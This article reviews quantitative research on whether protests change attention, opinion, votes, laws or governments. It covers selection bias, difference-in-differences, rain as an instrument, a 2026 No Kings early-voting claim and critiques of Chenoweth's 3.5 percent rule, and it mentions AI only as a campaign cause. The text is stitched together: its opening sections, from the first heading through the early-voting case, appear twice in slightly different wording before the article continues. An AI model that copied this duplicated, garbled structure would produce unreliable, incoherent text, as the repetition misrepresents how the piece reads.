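# Does Protest Change Policy, Elections and Public Opinion? The Quantitative Evidence and What It Means for Campaigns on AI

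## How can anyone tell whether a protest changed anything?

A protest is a public gathering, such as a march, a rally or a sit-in, at which people support a cause or oppose a policy or a government. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which logs political gatherings in the United States, recorded about 110,000 between January 2017 and May 2022. People have long asked whether protests achieve anything, but most of the research is recent. When Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) studied the conservative Tea Party rallies of 2009 in *Do Political Protests Matter*, they knew of almost no earlier work that had measured how protests affected later political outcomes. Economists and political scientists have since published dozens of estimates. The question matters to anyone deciding whether to spend years and money on organizing protests, including the groups that now campaign for limits on artificial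 intelligence (AI).

The estimates disagree with one another, and part of the reason is that researchers have measured different things.

### Five things a protest might change

Salience is how much attention the public or the media give an issue, whatever side they take. *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) measures it with counts of tweets and Google searches, and with a Gallup poll in which people name the country's most important problems. Opinion is what people think about the issue, such as whether the government should cap carbon emissions. Votes cover both whether people turn out and whom they choose. Laws can mean the bills that legislators propose or pass, or how a single member votes. A revised version of the paper, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (2024), adds evidence on laws. The fifth outcome, whether a government survives,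 is at stake in maximalist campaigns, which aim to remove a government, end an occupation or secede. A campaign for a reform can win while the same government stays in office.

A protest can change one of these outcomes without changing the others. A march may lead millions of people to search for the issue online without changing anyone's views. It may cause a backlash, shifting opinion or votes against the protesters' own side. Legislators may respond to a large crowd even if the average voter does not. Testing whether "protests work" therefore requires specifying the outcome, the place and the time period.

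### Why the obvious comparison misleads

For each of the five, the effect of a protest is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers need a substitute, and the easy choice is a place where no protest took place.

A protest's effect is hard to measure because people protest where opinion already leans their way or is already moving. In October 2025 Dana Fisher, who studies protest movements at American University, and a team of researchers surveyed 348 people at a rally in Washington against President Trump's administration. Nearly 90 percent placed themselves on the political left, according to Axios' *Your typical No Kings attendee in D.C., according to data* (2025). Most were highly educated and had voted for the Democratic candidate at the last presidential election, according to Brookings' *What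 the No Kings Day protest reveals about support for political violence* (2025). One Washington crowd doesn't represent the whole country, but towns with many such people probably voted differently from towns with few of them before any protest took place. Researchers call this problem selection, meaning that places with protests already differed from places without them.

The differences between places that protest and places that don't can go back decades. ICPSR's *A legacy of racial justice protests* summarises research by Raja and Pendergast, who found that the sit-ins of 1960, along with a county's social and economic make-up, predict where Black Lives Matter protests arose between 2014 and 2017. This selection may be weakening in the United States, though. The Ash Center's *The Resistance Reaches into Trump Country* reports that nearly 38 percent of counties saw a protest in June 2025,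 and that the share that had hosted at least one since 2017 passed 60 percent.

A related problem is reverse causation, in which a change in opinion causes the protest. *Do protests work*, an evidence review on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a study that only observes protests and support cannot show whether protests raised support or support caused protests. The review's author discloses a donation to the campaign group PauseAI US.

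A third difficulty is that the same news event can both set off protests and change public opinion. After a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis in May 2020, protests spread across the country and Americans' views on race shifted. Gethin and Pons point out that the death itself, and the media's discussion of it, might have changed those views even without the protests.

### A case from October 2026

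No Kings is a coalition of hundreds of organisations opposed to the Trump administration. For its fourth national day of action, on 17 October 2026, it asked people to vote early in the midterm elections, and KQED's *No Kings Draws Crowds With Focus On Early Voting* (2026) reported thousands of gatherings. The organisers had early-voting figures within days. According to the co-founders of Indivisible, a progressive group in the coalition, early voting was up 51 percent on 2022 in zip codes that hosted an event, against around 32 percent overall (Froomkin, 2026, *A quieter No Kings Day sends protesters to the polls*). The coalition's own post (No Kings, 2026) attributes the analysis to the political data firm TargetSmart and states that the baseline is the equivalent Saturday of the 2022 midterms and that the 32 percent is for 13 states.

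The gap is 19 percentage points, which is just one percentage subtracted from the other. (If support for a law goes from 40 to 44 percent, it has risen by 4 percentage points but by 10 percent. Reports of protest research often blur the two.)

The gap alone doesn't show that the events worked, because early voting was running ahead of 2022 before they took place. *What Early Voting Data Is Telling Us About The 2026 Midterms* (Beeton, 2026), written two days before the events, cites a JMC Analytics count that put early voting up 24 percent by 12 October. In the 14 states with data on party, the Democrats' lead among early voters had widened from 22 points to 29. A poll reported in ABC News' *Early vote shows Democratic enthusiasm high in some key states* (2026) also found that 72 percent of Democratic voters were certain to vote, compared with 65 percent of Republicans.

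That alone is enough to produce a gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that early voting rises 60 percent among Democrats everywhere and 10 percent among everyone else. A zip code where Democrats cast 80 of every 100 early ballots in 2022 would go from 100 ballots to 150, and one where they cast 40 of every 100 would go from 100 to 130. If the rallies are held in the first kind of zip code, where people inclined to organise them tend to live, early voting rises 50 percent in the host areas and 30 percent elsewhere, even though the rallies had no effect on it.

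Geography could do the same. Statewide early voting in Texas was 50 percent higher than at the same point four years earlier, according to PBS News' *Early voting jumps across Senate battlegrounds* (2026). If the host zip codes were disproportionately in states with large increases, the comparison would partly reflect differences between states.

No Kings also does not specify whether the 51 percent counts only ballots cast on the Saturday or all ballots cast up to that point. If it counts all of them, most were cast before the events.

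*In-person early voting hits record pace for midterms* (Boggs, 2026) reported that Americans had cast a record 51.3 million early ballots by 31 October. Early voting was already becoming more common, and many of these people would have voted on Election Day anyway. The organisers were openly trying to get people to vote early, so an earlier ballot may count as a success for them, but it could change a result only if the voter would otherwise have stayed at home.

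The events may still have had some effect. In Cache County, Utah, more than 500 people gathered at the courthouse and then paraded to a ballot drop box. Froomkin, who is sympathetic to the protesters, thinks they surely caused some of the rise but that it is hard to say how much. That seems right, and the organisers' figures cannot narrow it down.

### Looking for a fairer comparison

The 51-against-32 claim is a descriptive comparison, in which a researcher sorts places or campaigns by whether they had a protest, or how big it was, and lists what followed. The well-known claim that no government withstands the mobilisation of 3.5 percent of its people also began as one. Descriptive comparisons are useful for finding patterns, and sometimes the data allow nothing more, as with revolutions, which are few and unlike one another. But they don't correct for selection or reverse causation.

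The simplest fix is matching, where the researcher pairs each place that had a protest with one that did not but is similar on measured traits. For No Kings, that might mean comparing two zip codes in the same state with the same party registration, population, income and early vote in 2022. This would deal with the problem in my invented example of Democrats versus everyone else.

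## How can anyone tell whether a protest changed anything?

A protest is a public gathering, such as a march, a rally or a sit-in, to support a cause or oppose a policy or a government. According to Gethin and Pons (2024), in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, the Crowd Counting Consortium recorded about 110,000 political gatherings in the country between January 2017 and May 2022. People have long asked whether protests achieve anything, but most of the research is recent. When Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) studied the conservative Tea Party rallies of 2009 in *Do Political Protests Matter*, they knew of almost no earlier work that had measured how protests affected later political outcomes. Economists and political scientists have since published dozens of estimates. The answer matters to anyone deciding whether to spend years and money on organizing protests,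 including the groups that now campaign for limits on artificial intelligence (AI).

The estimates disagree with one another, partly because researchers have measured different things.

### Five things a protest might change

Salience is how much attention the public or the media give an issue, whatever side they take. Gethin and Pons measure it with counts of tweets and Google searches, and with a Gallup poll in which people name the country's most important problems. Opinion is what people think about the issue, such as whether the government should cap carbon emissions. Votes cover turnout and whom people choose. Effects on laws can be measured by the bills legislators propose, the bills they pass, or how a single member votes. *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (2024), a revised version of Gethin and Pons's paper, adds evidence of this kind. The fifth outcome is whether a government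 survives, which is at stake in a maximalist campaign, one that seeks to remove a government, end an occupation or secede. A campaign for a reform can win while the same government stays in office.

A protest can change one of these outcomes without changing the others. A march may prompt millions of people to search online without changing anyone's views. It may cause a backlash, shifting opinion or votes against the protesters' side. Legislators may react to a large crowd even though the average voter has not. So the claim that "protests work" can be tested only once someone specifies the outcome, the place and the length of time.

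### Why the obvious comparison misleads

For each of the five, the effect of a protest is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody observes what would have happened, so researchers need a substitute. The easy choice is a place that had no protest.

It is hard to tell whether a protest changed anything because people protest where opinion already leans their way, or is already moving. In October 2025 Dana Fisher, who studies protest movements at American University, and a team of researchers surveyed 348 people at a rally in Washington against President Trump's administration. Nearly 90 percent placed themselves on the political left, according to Axios' *Your typical No Kings attendee in D.C., according to data* (2025). Most were highly educated and had voted for the Democratic candidate at the last presidential election, according to Brookings'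 *What the No Kings Day protest reveals about support for political violence* (2025). One Washington crowd does not represent the whole country, but towns full of such people probably voted differently from towns with hardly any, even before the protests. Researchers call this problem selection, meaning that places with protests already differed from places without them.

Differences between places with and without protests can go back decades. ICPSR's *A legacy of racial justice protests* summarises research by Raja and Pendergast, who found that the sit-ins of 1960, along with a county's social and economic make-up, predict where Black Lives Matter protests arose between 2014 and 2017. This selection may be weakening in the United States, though. Nearly 38 percent of counties had a protest in June 2025, and well over 60 percent had hosted one at some point, according to the Ash Center's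 *The Resistance Reaches into Trump Country*.

Reverse causation is a related problem, in which a change in opinion brings out the crowd. *Do protests work*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum whose author discloses a donation to the campaign group PauseAI US, notes that researchers who only observe protest and public support rising together cannot tell which caused the other.

A news event can also cause both protest and a change in opinion. After a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis in May 2020, protests spread across the country and Americans' views on race shifted. Gethin and Pons point out that the death and the media's discussion of it might have changed those views even without the protests.

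### A case from October 2026

No Kings is a coalition of hundreds of organisations opposed to the Trump administration. For its fourth national day of action, on 17 October 2026, it asked people to vote early in the midterm elections, and KQED's *No Kings Draws Crowds With Focus On Early Voting* (2026) reported thousands of gatherings. Within days, the co-founders of Indivisible, a progressive group in the coalition, said that early voting was up 51 percent on 2022 in zip codes that hosted an event, compared with around 32 percent overall (Froomkin, 2026, *A quieter No Kings Day sends protesters to the polls*). The coalition's own post (No Kings, 2026) credits the analysis to the political data firm TargetSmart. It says the baseline is the equivalent Saturday of the 2022 midterms and the 32 percent figure covers 13 states.

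The gap is 19 percentage points, which is just one percentage subtracted from the other. (If support for a law goes from 40 to 44 percent, it has risen by 4 percentage points but by 10 percent. Reports of protest research often blur the two.)

The gap alone doesn't show that the events worked, because early voting was already running ahead of 2022 before anybody gathered. *What Early Voting Data Is Telling Us About The 2026 Midterms* (Beeton, 2026), written two days before the events, cites a JMC Analytics count that had early voting up 24 percent by 12 October. In the 14 states with data on party, the Democrats' lead among early voters had widened from 22 points to 29. Democrats were also more likely to say they were certain to vote, by 72 percent to 65 percent for Republicans, in a poll reported in ABC News' *Early vote shows Democratic enthusiasm high in some key states* (2026).

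If early voting rises more among Democrats than among everyone else, that alone could produce a gap between areas that hosted rallies and areas that didn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that early voting rises 60 percent among Democrats everywhere and 10 percent among everyone else. In a zip code where Democrats cast 80 of every 100 early ballots in 2022, the total goes from 100 to 150. Where they cast 40 of every 100, it goes from 100 to 130. People inclined to organise rallies tend to live in the first sort of zip code. If the rallies are held there, early voting rises 50 percent in the host areas and 30 percent elsewhere, even though the rallies had no effect on it.

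Geography could do the same. Statewide early voting in Texas was up 50 percent from the same point four years earlier, according to PBS News' *Early voting jumps across Senate battlegrounds* (2026). If the host zip codes were disproportionately in states with large increases, the comparison would partly reflect differences between states.

No Kings also does not specify whether the 51 percent counts only ballots cast on the Saturday or all ballots cast up to that point. If it counts all of them, most were cast before the events began.

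An early ballot adds to the final tally only if the voter would otherwise have stayed at home. Boggs (2026) reported in *In-person early voting hits record pace for midterms* that Americans had cast a record 51.3 million early ballots by 31 October, continuing an existing trend. Many of these voters would have voted on Election Day. For organisers who were openly trying to get people to vote early, moving those votes forward may still count as a success.

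None of this shows that the events had no effect. In Cache County, Utah, more than 500 people gathered at the courthouse and then paraded to a ballot drop box. Froomkin, who is sympathetic to the protesters, thinks they surely caused some of the national rise, but that it is hard to say how much. That seems right, and we cannot narrow it down from the organisers' figures.

### Looking for a fairer comparison

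The 51-against-32 claim is a descriptive comparison, in which someone sorts places or campaigns by whether they had a protest, or how big it was, and lists what followed. These comparisons are good for finding patterns, and sometimes the data allow nothing better, as with revolutions, which are few and unlike one another. But they don't correct for selection or reverse causation.

The simplest fix is matching, which pairs each place that had a protest with a place that did not but is similar on measured traits. For No Kings, that might mean two zip codes in the same state with the same party registration, population, income and early vote in 2022. This would remove the gap that Democratic enthusiasm would create even without a protest, but not the influence of unmeasured factors, such as an energetic local party chapter that organises the rally and also knocks on doors all month.

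Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in places with more protest with the change in places with less. A county that always votes Democratic doesn't distort the comparison, because the researcher looks only at how much it changed. The 19-point gap is a rough version of this method, since both percentages measure change since 2022. A proper version would subtract the rise in zip codes without events, which No Kings does not report. The method is valid only if both groups of places would have changed by the same amount without the protests. That is hard to believe over four years in which one party's voters may have become much more enthusiastic. A tighter test would compare host zip codes with similar ones in the week before 17 October and again in the week after.

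Gethin and Pons show how much the assumption can matter. They first estimated that tweets about a protest's cause rose by 1.1 standard deviations more in counties with at least one protest than in other counties (a standard deviation measures how widely the counties ordinarily vary). They then let counties follow different trends according to their Democratic vote, Black population and share of college graduates. The estimate fell to about 0.25 standard deviations, or 23 percent of its original size, and the equivalent estimate for Google searches fell to 18 percent. Both were still too large to put down to chance, but most of the original gap came from other differences between counties that held protests and those that didn't.

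Difference-in-differences also does not account for spillovers, the effects of a protest on people elsewhere, for example through national news. Suppose support for a reform rises from 40 to 46 percent in counties with protests and from 40 to 44 percent in counties without. The estimated effect is 2 percentage points. If television coverage of the protests caused the entire rise in both groups, the true effect was 6 points in the first group and 4 in the second, so the estimate is far too low. The method can also overstate the effect. If coverage turns distant viewers against the protesters and their support for the reform falls, the estimate counts that fall as a gain in the counties with protests.

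An event study can detect national effects because the researcher follows the whole country day by day and looks for a break when the protests start. This takes a lot of data. Gethin and Pons used a survey of about 1,000 adults a day from July 2019 to January 2021. An event study alone cannot separate the effect of a protest from the effect of whatever set it off, so they ran a second analysis on movements that organisers had planned months ahead and that no single news event had triggered, such as the Women's Marches. People also start talking about a march before it happens, which makes the "before" period a less reliable baseline.

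Published early-vote totals allow a crude event study of No Kings. The University of Florida's Election Lab had counted 6.2 million early votes by 15 October, 8 million by the 16th and 16.1 million by the 21st. Early votes rose by about 1.8 million in the last day before the events and by about 1.6 million a day over the next five days. The totals show no surge, but a modest increase could easily go undetected because states open their polling places on different dates and report in batches.

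### Using the weather

An instrumental variable is something that shifts protest attendance by chance, which lets researchers isolate the effect of attendance. Madestam and colleagues used rain. The Tea Party rallies took place on a date fixed in advance, 15 April 2009, and fewer people go to a rally when it rains. Among places equally likely to get rain on an April day, it was a matter of luck which ones did, and those places tended to have smaller rallies than similar places that stayed dry.

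The estimate is a ratio, and invented numbers show how it works. Take counties of 100,000 people. Rain on the day of the rally keeps 100 people away, or 0.1 percent of the population. At the next election the protesters' side gets 1,000 fewer votes in the rainy counties than in the dry ones, or 1 percent of the population. If the rain cost votes only by keeping protesters at home, then 100 missing protesters cost 1,000 votes:

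votes per protester = effect of rain on votes ÷ effect of rain on attendance = 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10

If a protest gains ten votes for each marcher, nine of them would have to come through friends the marcher persuades, a local group that forms at the rally, or coverage in the town's newspaper.

That calculation depends on the exclusion restriction, the assumption that the instrument affects the outcome only through protest attendance. Suppose rain also lost the same side 0.4 percent in another way, such as by washing out a fundraising event. The protest then accounts for only 0.6 percent, so the true answer is 6 votes per protester, but the formula still gives 10. Dividing by a number as small as 0.1 also magnifies errors, so an error of 0.1 in the numerator changes the answer by a whole vote per protester. If crowd counts catch only half the people whom the rain kept away, the denominator falls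 to 0.05 and the answer doubles to 20.

Rain would not work as an instrument for the No Kings protest on 17 October, because polling places in many states were open that day and a downpour would have discouraged early voters directly. For the Tea Party, the election was more than a year away, so it is easier to defend the assumption that rain affected votes only through the size of the protests, though critics dispute that this is ever true. Even a perfect instrument measures only the effect of protesters whose attendance depends on the weather, who may be less committed than those who turn up in any conditions. The estimate will also be too low if a big rally in a dry county moves voters in the rainy county next door, because that shrinks the difference between the two.

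### Letting the researcher toss the coin

In a survey experiment, researchers show a random half of the respondents an article or video about a protest, show the rest something unrelated, and ask everyone the same questions. Because chance decides who sees the protest, selection and reverse causation cannot explain the difference in answers. But the setting is unrealistic. Many respondents would never have chosen to read about the protest, and they answer minutes later, alone, without friends arguing the other side or competing news coverage the next morning. The opinions they report may fade before anyone votes. Survey experiments also miss any effect a protest has by building organisations or frightening legislators. If the protest is real and famous, the comparison group has probably already heard of it, which makes its effect look smaller than it was.

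### How sure an estimate is

Researchers usually report an estimate with a standard error, which indicates how far the estimate would typically be from the truth by chance if they repeated the study on fresh samples. The range from two standard errors below the estimate to two above it contains the truth about 95 times in 100. An estimated gain of 2 percentage points with a standard error of 0.5 gives a range of 1 to 3, so the protest very probably helped. With a standard error of 2, the range is −2 to 6, which is consistent with a large success, no effect or a mild backlash.

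A result of "no significant effect" can mean that the study was too small to detect anything, or that it was large enough to rule out all but tiny effects. Gethin and Pons call the second kind of result a "precise null".

A comparison can be misleading even when its standard error is small. TargetSmart uses the records of millions of voters, so chance can hardly explain a gap of 19 points. The host zip codes did see a bigger rise, but that could be because of who lives there rather than the protests.

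## Does mobilising 3.5 percent of a population guarantee success?

Mobilising 3.5 percent of a population does not guarantee success. At least two campaigns have passed that mark and failed, and Erica Chenoweth, the Harvard political scientist who made the figure famous, calls it a rule of thumb. Many campaigners treat it as a law. The 50501 movement, which organised nationwide protests against President Trump in April 2025, told supporters that once 3.5 percent of the population takes part in sustained peaceful resistance, "transformative change is inevitable", according to the *3.5% rule* article on Kris Yotam's wiki.

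The No Kings early-voting figures covered millions of ballots, but the 3.5 percent figure depends on about ten campaigns.

### What Chenoweth and Stephan counted

In 2006 Chenoweth was finishing a doctorate on terrorism when a workshop introduced them to the argument that unarmed movements can do better than armed ones. The evidence was mostly case studies of famous successes, and Chenoweth kept thinking of failures such as Tiananmen Square. Another participant, the political scientist Maria Stephan, challenged Chenoweth to design a study that would settle the question (*The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy*, Harvard Magazine, 2025). The two built the Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO) dataset and published the results in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011).

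The dataset covers 323 maximalist campaigns from 1900 to 2006, each with at least 1,000 participants. Williamson (2018) explains in *A long walk to freedom?*, a thesis that reanalyses the data, that a campaign meant a continuous series of mass actions in pursuit of a political goal, so a one-off march or riot did not qualify.

A campaign counted as a success if it fully achieved its goal within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome, according to the Commons Library, an online collection for activists. Each case required a judgement based on histories and news reports. India's independence movement counts as only a partial success because the British took more than a year to leave. The American civil rights movement is not in the dataset because it sought to reform the government rather than remove it.

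Chenoweth and Stephan then sorted the campaigns by their main method. They counted a campaign as nonviolent if it relied mostly on unarmed methods such as marches, strikes and boycotts, even if some of its supporters threw stones. The violent campaigns were armed insurgencies.

By this count, 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 percent of the violent ones. The nonviolent campaigns had, on average, four times as many participants, and made up 20 of the 25 largest. Chenoweth and Stephan think size explains much of the difference. People who can't or won't carry a weapon can still join a strike, and a large, varied crowd is more likely to include friends or relatives of the police. When Serbs converged on Belgrade in 2000 to demand that Slobodan Milošević leave office, police ignored an order to fire, and some of them later said they thought they had seen a friend or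 relative in the crowd.

### From 5 percent to 3.5 percent

The idea of a threshold is older than the dataset. In *The Rebel's Dilemma* (1995), the political scientist Mark Lichbach proposed that 5 percent of a population could topple a government, and that no opposition movement could hope to mobilise more than that. The upper limit comes from the free-rider problem. If a revolt succeeds, people who stayed at home also live under the new government, so most people leave the risk to others.

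Chenoweth tested Lichbach's idea against the NAVCO data and found that no campaign had failed once 3.5 percent of the population had taken part. They announced the result in a 2013 talk at TEDxBoulder, published as *Civil Resistance and the "3.5% Rule"* (Chenoweth 2013). In 2019 they repeated the claim to the BBC, saying "there weren't any campaigns that had failed" past that level. Transcend's *The '3.5% Rule'* reprints the BBC article.

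The 3.5 percent figure refers to peak participation, which is the number of people at a campaign's largest event as a share of the population, not the total who ever took part. Chenoweth's talk caused some confusion by referring to sustained participation. Tanner (2021), in *The rule of 3.5% has been broken*, explains that the animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere repeated the "sustained" version for years before noticing the difference. The 50501 movement was still repeating that version in 2025.

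Chenoweth gives several reasons why a crowd that large might bring down a government. It can stop much of a country's economy. It usually indicates far wider support among people who stay at home. It may also convince officials and officers that the government is finished, so they change sides.

Chenoweth revisited the claim in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020). The table below shows successful campaigns that passed the threshold according to the paper, along with the Philippines, which comes from the BBC article, and the two failures Chenoweth has identified.

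| Campaign | What happened |
|---|---|
| People Power, Philippines, 1986 | President Marcos fled the country |
| Singing Revolution, Estonia, 1987–91 | Independence from the Soviet Union |
| Velvet Revolution, Czechoslovakia, 1989 | The Communist Party gave up power |
| Fall of communism, Albania, early 1990s | One-party rule ended |
| Rose Revolution, Georgia, 2003 | President Shevardnadze resigned |
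| Cedar Revolution, Lebanon, 2005 | Syrian troops withdrew |
| Protests in Egypt, 2012–13 | The army removed President Morsi |
| Protests in Sudan, 2019 | The army removed President Bashir |
| Brunei, 1962 (about 4 percent) | Failed |
| Bahrain, 2011–14 (over 6 percent) | Failed |

Some of these successes are less inspiring than they sound. Morsi was an elected president, and the army that removed him went on to run the country. In Sudan, the generals seized power again in 2021. Chenoweth acknowledges that a campaign's gains are not guaranteed to last.

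### How much a perfect record proves

The 2013 claim that every campaign above 3.5 percent succeeded was based on a small number of campaigns. *Magic Numbers Are No Shortcut to Strategy*, a critical essay in Convergence, a magazine for left-wing organisers, ranks the Palestinian uprising of 1990 eleventh by size in the dataset, with 3.45 percent of the population. That leaves about ten campaigns above 3.5 percent.

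Suppose that campaigns this large really fail one time in four. The chance that ten in a row succeed is then 0.75 multiplied by itself ten times, or 5.6 percent. That is unlikely but not absurd, so ten successes out of ten can't quite rule out a failure rate of one in four. More generally, if the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n campaigns is:

(1 − p)^n

If none of n campaigns failed, the highest failure rate the data can't confidently exclude is the one that would give a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures. This 95 percent upper bound is close to 3/n when n is large. With ten campaigns, 3/n gives 30 percent and the exact answer is 26 percent. Getting the bound down to 1 percent would take about 300 campaigns above the threshold with no failures. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) reports only 325 nonviolent maximalist campaigns of any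 size between 1900 and 2019.

Even 26 percent is too optimistic, for two reasons. First, the calculation assumes that the campaigns were independent. Estonia, Czechoslovakia and Albania all threw off communist rule within a few years of each other, as Soviet power collapsed, so they are closer to one case than to three.

The other problem is that the rule's perfect record depends on where the line is drawn. In any list of campaigns sorted by size, a line just above the largest failure will have only successes over it. Chenoweth and Stephan coded the Palestinian uprising as a failure, and the 3.5 percent line falls just above it, the largest failure in the original data. If the line were at 3.4 percent, the record would be one failure in eleven campaigns. As the Convergence essay points out, a literal reading of the rule implies that the Palestinians would have ended the occupation if they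 had brought out 152,000 people instead of 150,000.

Adding the two exceptions, Brunei and Bahrain, to the ten successes makes two failures in twelve, or 17 percent, and raises the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate to about 44 percent. Also counting Egypt and Sudan, two successes that came after the original data ended, gives two failures in fourteen, or 14 percent, with an upper bound of about 39 percent. These totals are rough because they start from a ranking in one version of the dataset, which Chenoweth has revised several times, but only a very different list would come close to showing a guarantee. Bahrain is also an exception to Lichbach's older rule, since its turnout was above 5 percent.

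Chenoweth defends the rule by noting that Brunei and Bahrain were small monarchies with powerful foreign backers, Britain and Saudi Arabia respectively. That is true, and Saudi troops entered Bahrain. Percentages are also less reliable in small countries. Brunei had fewer than 100,000 people in 1962, so 4 percent was under 4,000. Bahrain had about 1.2 million, so 3.5 percent was a little over 40,000. But foreign backing is not rare, and a rule that excludes governments propped up by a strong ally is much weaker than the original.

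Venezuela may be another exception. Chenoweth writes that millions of people turned out against its president, Nicolás Maduro, in 2017 and 2019, and he stayed in office for years afterwards. The country had around 30 million people, so a crowd of just over a million on a single day would have reached 3.5 percent. Chenoweth doesn't list Venezuela as an exception, presumably because no single day's crowd was big enough, but nobody counts crowds that size precisely, and a generous estimate would make it a third exception.

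Very large campaigns still seem to win more often than small ones, though this doesn't show that they win because of their size. If the largest campaigns had only the same 53 percent chance of success as other nonviolent ones, ten successes in a row would happen about once in 570 tries. Choosing the threshold after looking at the data doesn't invalidate this calculation, because it gives the chance that the ten largest campaigns would all succeed, wherever the threshold is set. The clustering of campaigns in 1989 does weaken it, but probably not enough to account for the pattern.

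### Do crowds win, or do winners draw crowds?

People protest where opinion is already moving, and crowds may likewise grow because a government is already falling. A campaign might bring out 0.5 percent of the population every week for months, until business allies desert the government and the police stop making arrests. Joining is then safe, and 4 percent of the population turns out on the day the president leaves. A researcher would record a peak of 4 percent and a success. In another country the police stay loyal, the crowds never grow, and the researcher records 0.5 percent and a failure. In a dataset of countries like these, every campaign above 3.5 percent would succeed even if the final surge had no effect.

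The coding rules make this worse because they use only the largest event, which for a winning campaign may well be a celebration of its victory.

This is an extreme version, and the truth is probably a mixture. The Belgrade police disobeyed because of who was in the crowd, so turnout can cause defections as well as follow them. To separate these effects, a researcher would need to know whether the crowd in each campaign had already passed 3.5 percent when the first generals wavered, which the peak turnout figure alone doesn't show.

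Williamson studied timing in 250 armed and unarmed campaigns from 1945 to 2006. Successful nonviolent campaigns mostly win early, and a nonviolent campaign's chances fall the longer it lasts, as participants leave and security forces become less likely to defect. He infers that the advantage of nonviolence is temporary. The pattern is also consistent with reverse causation, since a government that was already about to fall would fall quickly.

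Chenoweth disputes the suggestion that nonviolent movements succeed only against weak governments, arguing that governments often look immovable until a movement topples them, and observers then decide they must have been weak all along. Chenoweth also reports that nonviolent campaigns do better than violent ones even after adjusting for the type of regime, its military capacity and how harshly it represses opponents. Those adjustments help, but they can't capture whether army officers have privately turned against the president, which can both draw a crowd and decide the outcome.

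Aiming for 3.5 percent is also a problem because the organisers of the campaigns in the data had never heard of the figure. They built up to such crowds through organisation and planning, which Chenoweth thinks mattered about as much as the crowds themselves. A group that tries to reach 3.5 percent by advertising on social media might get the turnout without that groundwork. Chenoweth writes in the 2020 paper that nobody knows whether the rule will hold when people deliberately try to meet it.

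### Missing campaigns and thrown stones

In a 2020 article, the political scientist Alexei Anisin argued that the dataset leaves out failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent revolutions, which would make nonviolence look more effective than it is. He also argued that it does not account for unarmed violence, such as fighting with sticks and stones or burning cars, which was pivotal in some revolutions.

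Failed movements are easier to miss. A protest that a government crushes in its first week may leave no trace in an encyclopedia, whereas the Velvet Revolution is widely remembered. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, calls this a streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under the lamp because that is where the light is. Dworschak reproduced the book's main results from its data, but it is harder to know how many campaigns are missing from those data.

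For every 100 nonviolent campaigns in the data, 53 succeeded. If researchers missed 20 failures for every 100 campaigns they found, the success rate drops to 53 in 120, or 44 percent. To bring it down to the 26 percent of the violent campaigns, they would have to have missed about 104 failures for every 100 campaigns they found, or fewer if they had also missed successful armed revolutions. Omissions could therefore easily shrink the gap, but they would have to be very large to close it. The 3.5 percent claim is much more fragile, because a single missed failure above that threshold would disprove it. Brunei's 1962 uprising falls inside the original period, so the first version of the data must have either omitted it or put its turnout too low.

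The complaint about unarmed violence is partly about how movements are classified. In Serbia, protesters drove a bulldozer through police lines and set fire to the parliament building, according to the Convergence essay, and Egyptians burned police stations in January 2011. Both uprisings count as nonviolent because the protesters did not form an army. The book therefore compares mostly unarmed movements with armed insurgencies. That comparison can't settle whether breaking windows helps or hurts a march, though people often cite it as if it could.

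Chenoweth has responded to the critics mainly by revising the data. In *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, Chenoweth and Shay (2022) corrected known errors in one version of the data, added cases and recorded details for each year of 389 campaigns between 1945 and 2013. They found that incidental violence by protesters had become more common. A separate expansion of the original list to 2019 has 628 maximalist campaigns, nearly twice as many as the first. Of the 565 that had ended, 51 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded outright and another 16 percent had limited success, compared with 26 and 12 percent of the violent ones. Chenoweth thinks organised armed groups within an otherwise unarmed movement reduce its chances, while unarmed violence has more ambiguous effects.

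The near-identical success rates are only partly reassuring, because the same research group decided what counted as a campaign and as a success.

Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed the book in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* and report that some results were misstated in ways that favoured civil resistance, while others changed after modest, reasonable alterations to the statistical models. They also reject the book's instrumental variables because they find the underlying assumptions implausible. They conclude that the evidence gives no clear basis for thinking nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective than violent ones, but say this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires.

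Chenoweth and Stephan had posted an erratum and 13 pages of corrected tables that April. In August they released a working paper, "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong", listed on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page. A study led by Ilker Kalin also found that nonviolent movements succeed more often and more quickly, according to Stockholm University's *Nonviolent Movements Not Only Win — They Win Faster* (2026).

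This dispute over the comparison with armed revolt is far from settled. It matters less for the 3.5 percent figure, which comes from a table of turnout and outcomes, not a statistical model. Besides the weaknesses already described, many of the turnout estimates are little better than guesses, especially for the early twentieth century.

In the 2020 paper Chenoweth conceded most of this. They called 3.5 percent a descriptive statistic about historical movements, and the rule a tendency, not a law. They also noted that most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 percent. These concessions seem to be less widely known than the talk. The Convergence author complains that Chenoweth still uses the word "rule" and has done little to discourage people from treating the figure as a target.

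### Recent campaigns win less often

From the 1960s until about 2010, more than 40 percent of nonviolent maximalist campaigns succeeded, with a high of 65 percent in the 1990s. Since 2010, under 34 percent have succeeded, compared with 8 percent of armed campaigns. Both kinds have become less likely to win, but the relative advantage of nonviolence has grown. Chenoweth and Shay say the decline began in 2001. Chenoweth (2022), in *Can nonviolent resistance survive COVID-19?*, reports that the success rates of nonviolent campaigns were at their lowest in more than a century.

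The fall came as the number of new nonviolent campaigns rose from 60 between 2000 and 2009 to 96 between 2010 and 2019. One possible explanation is that people now start campaigns with poorer prospects. Chenoweth considered whether the decline might be a side effect of the growing numbers, but noticed that armed campaigns were also losing effectiveness even though they had become rarer.

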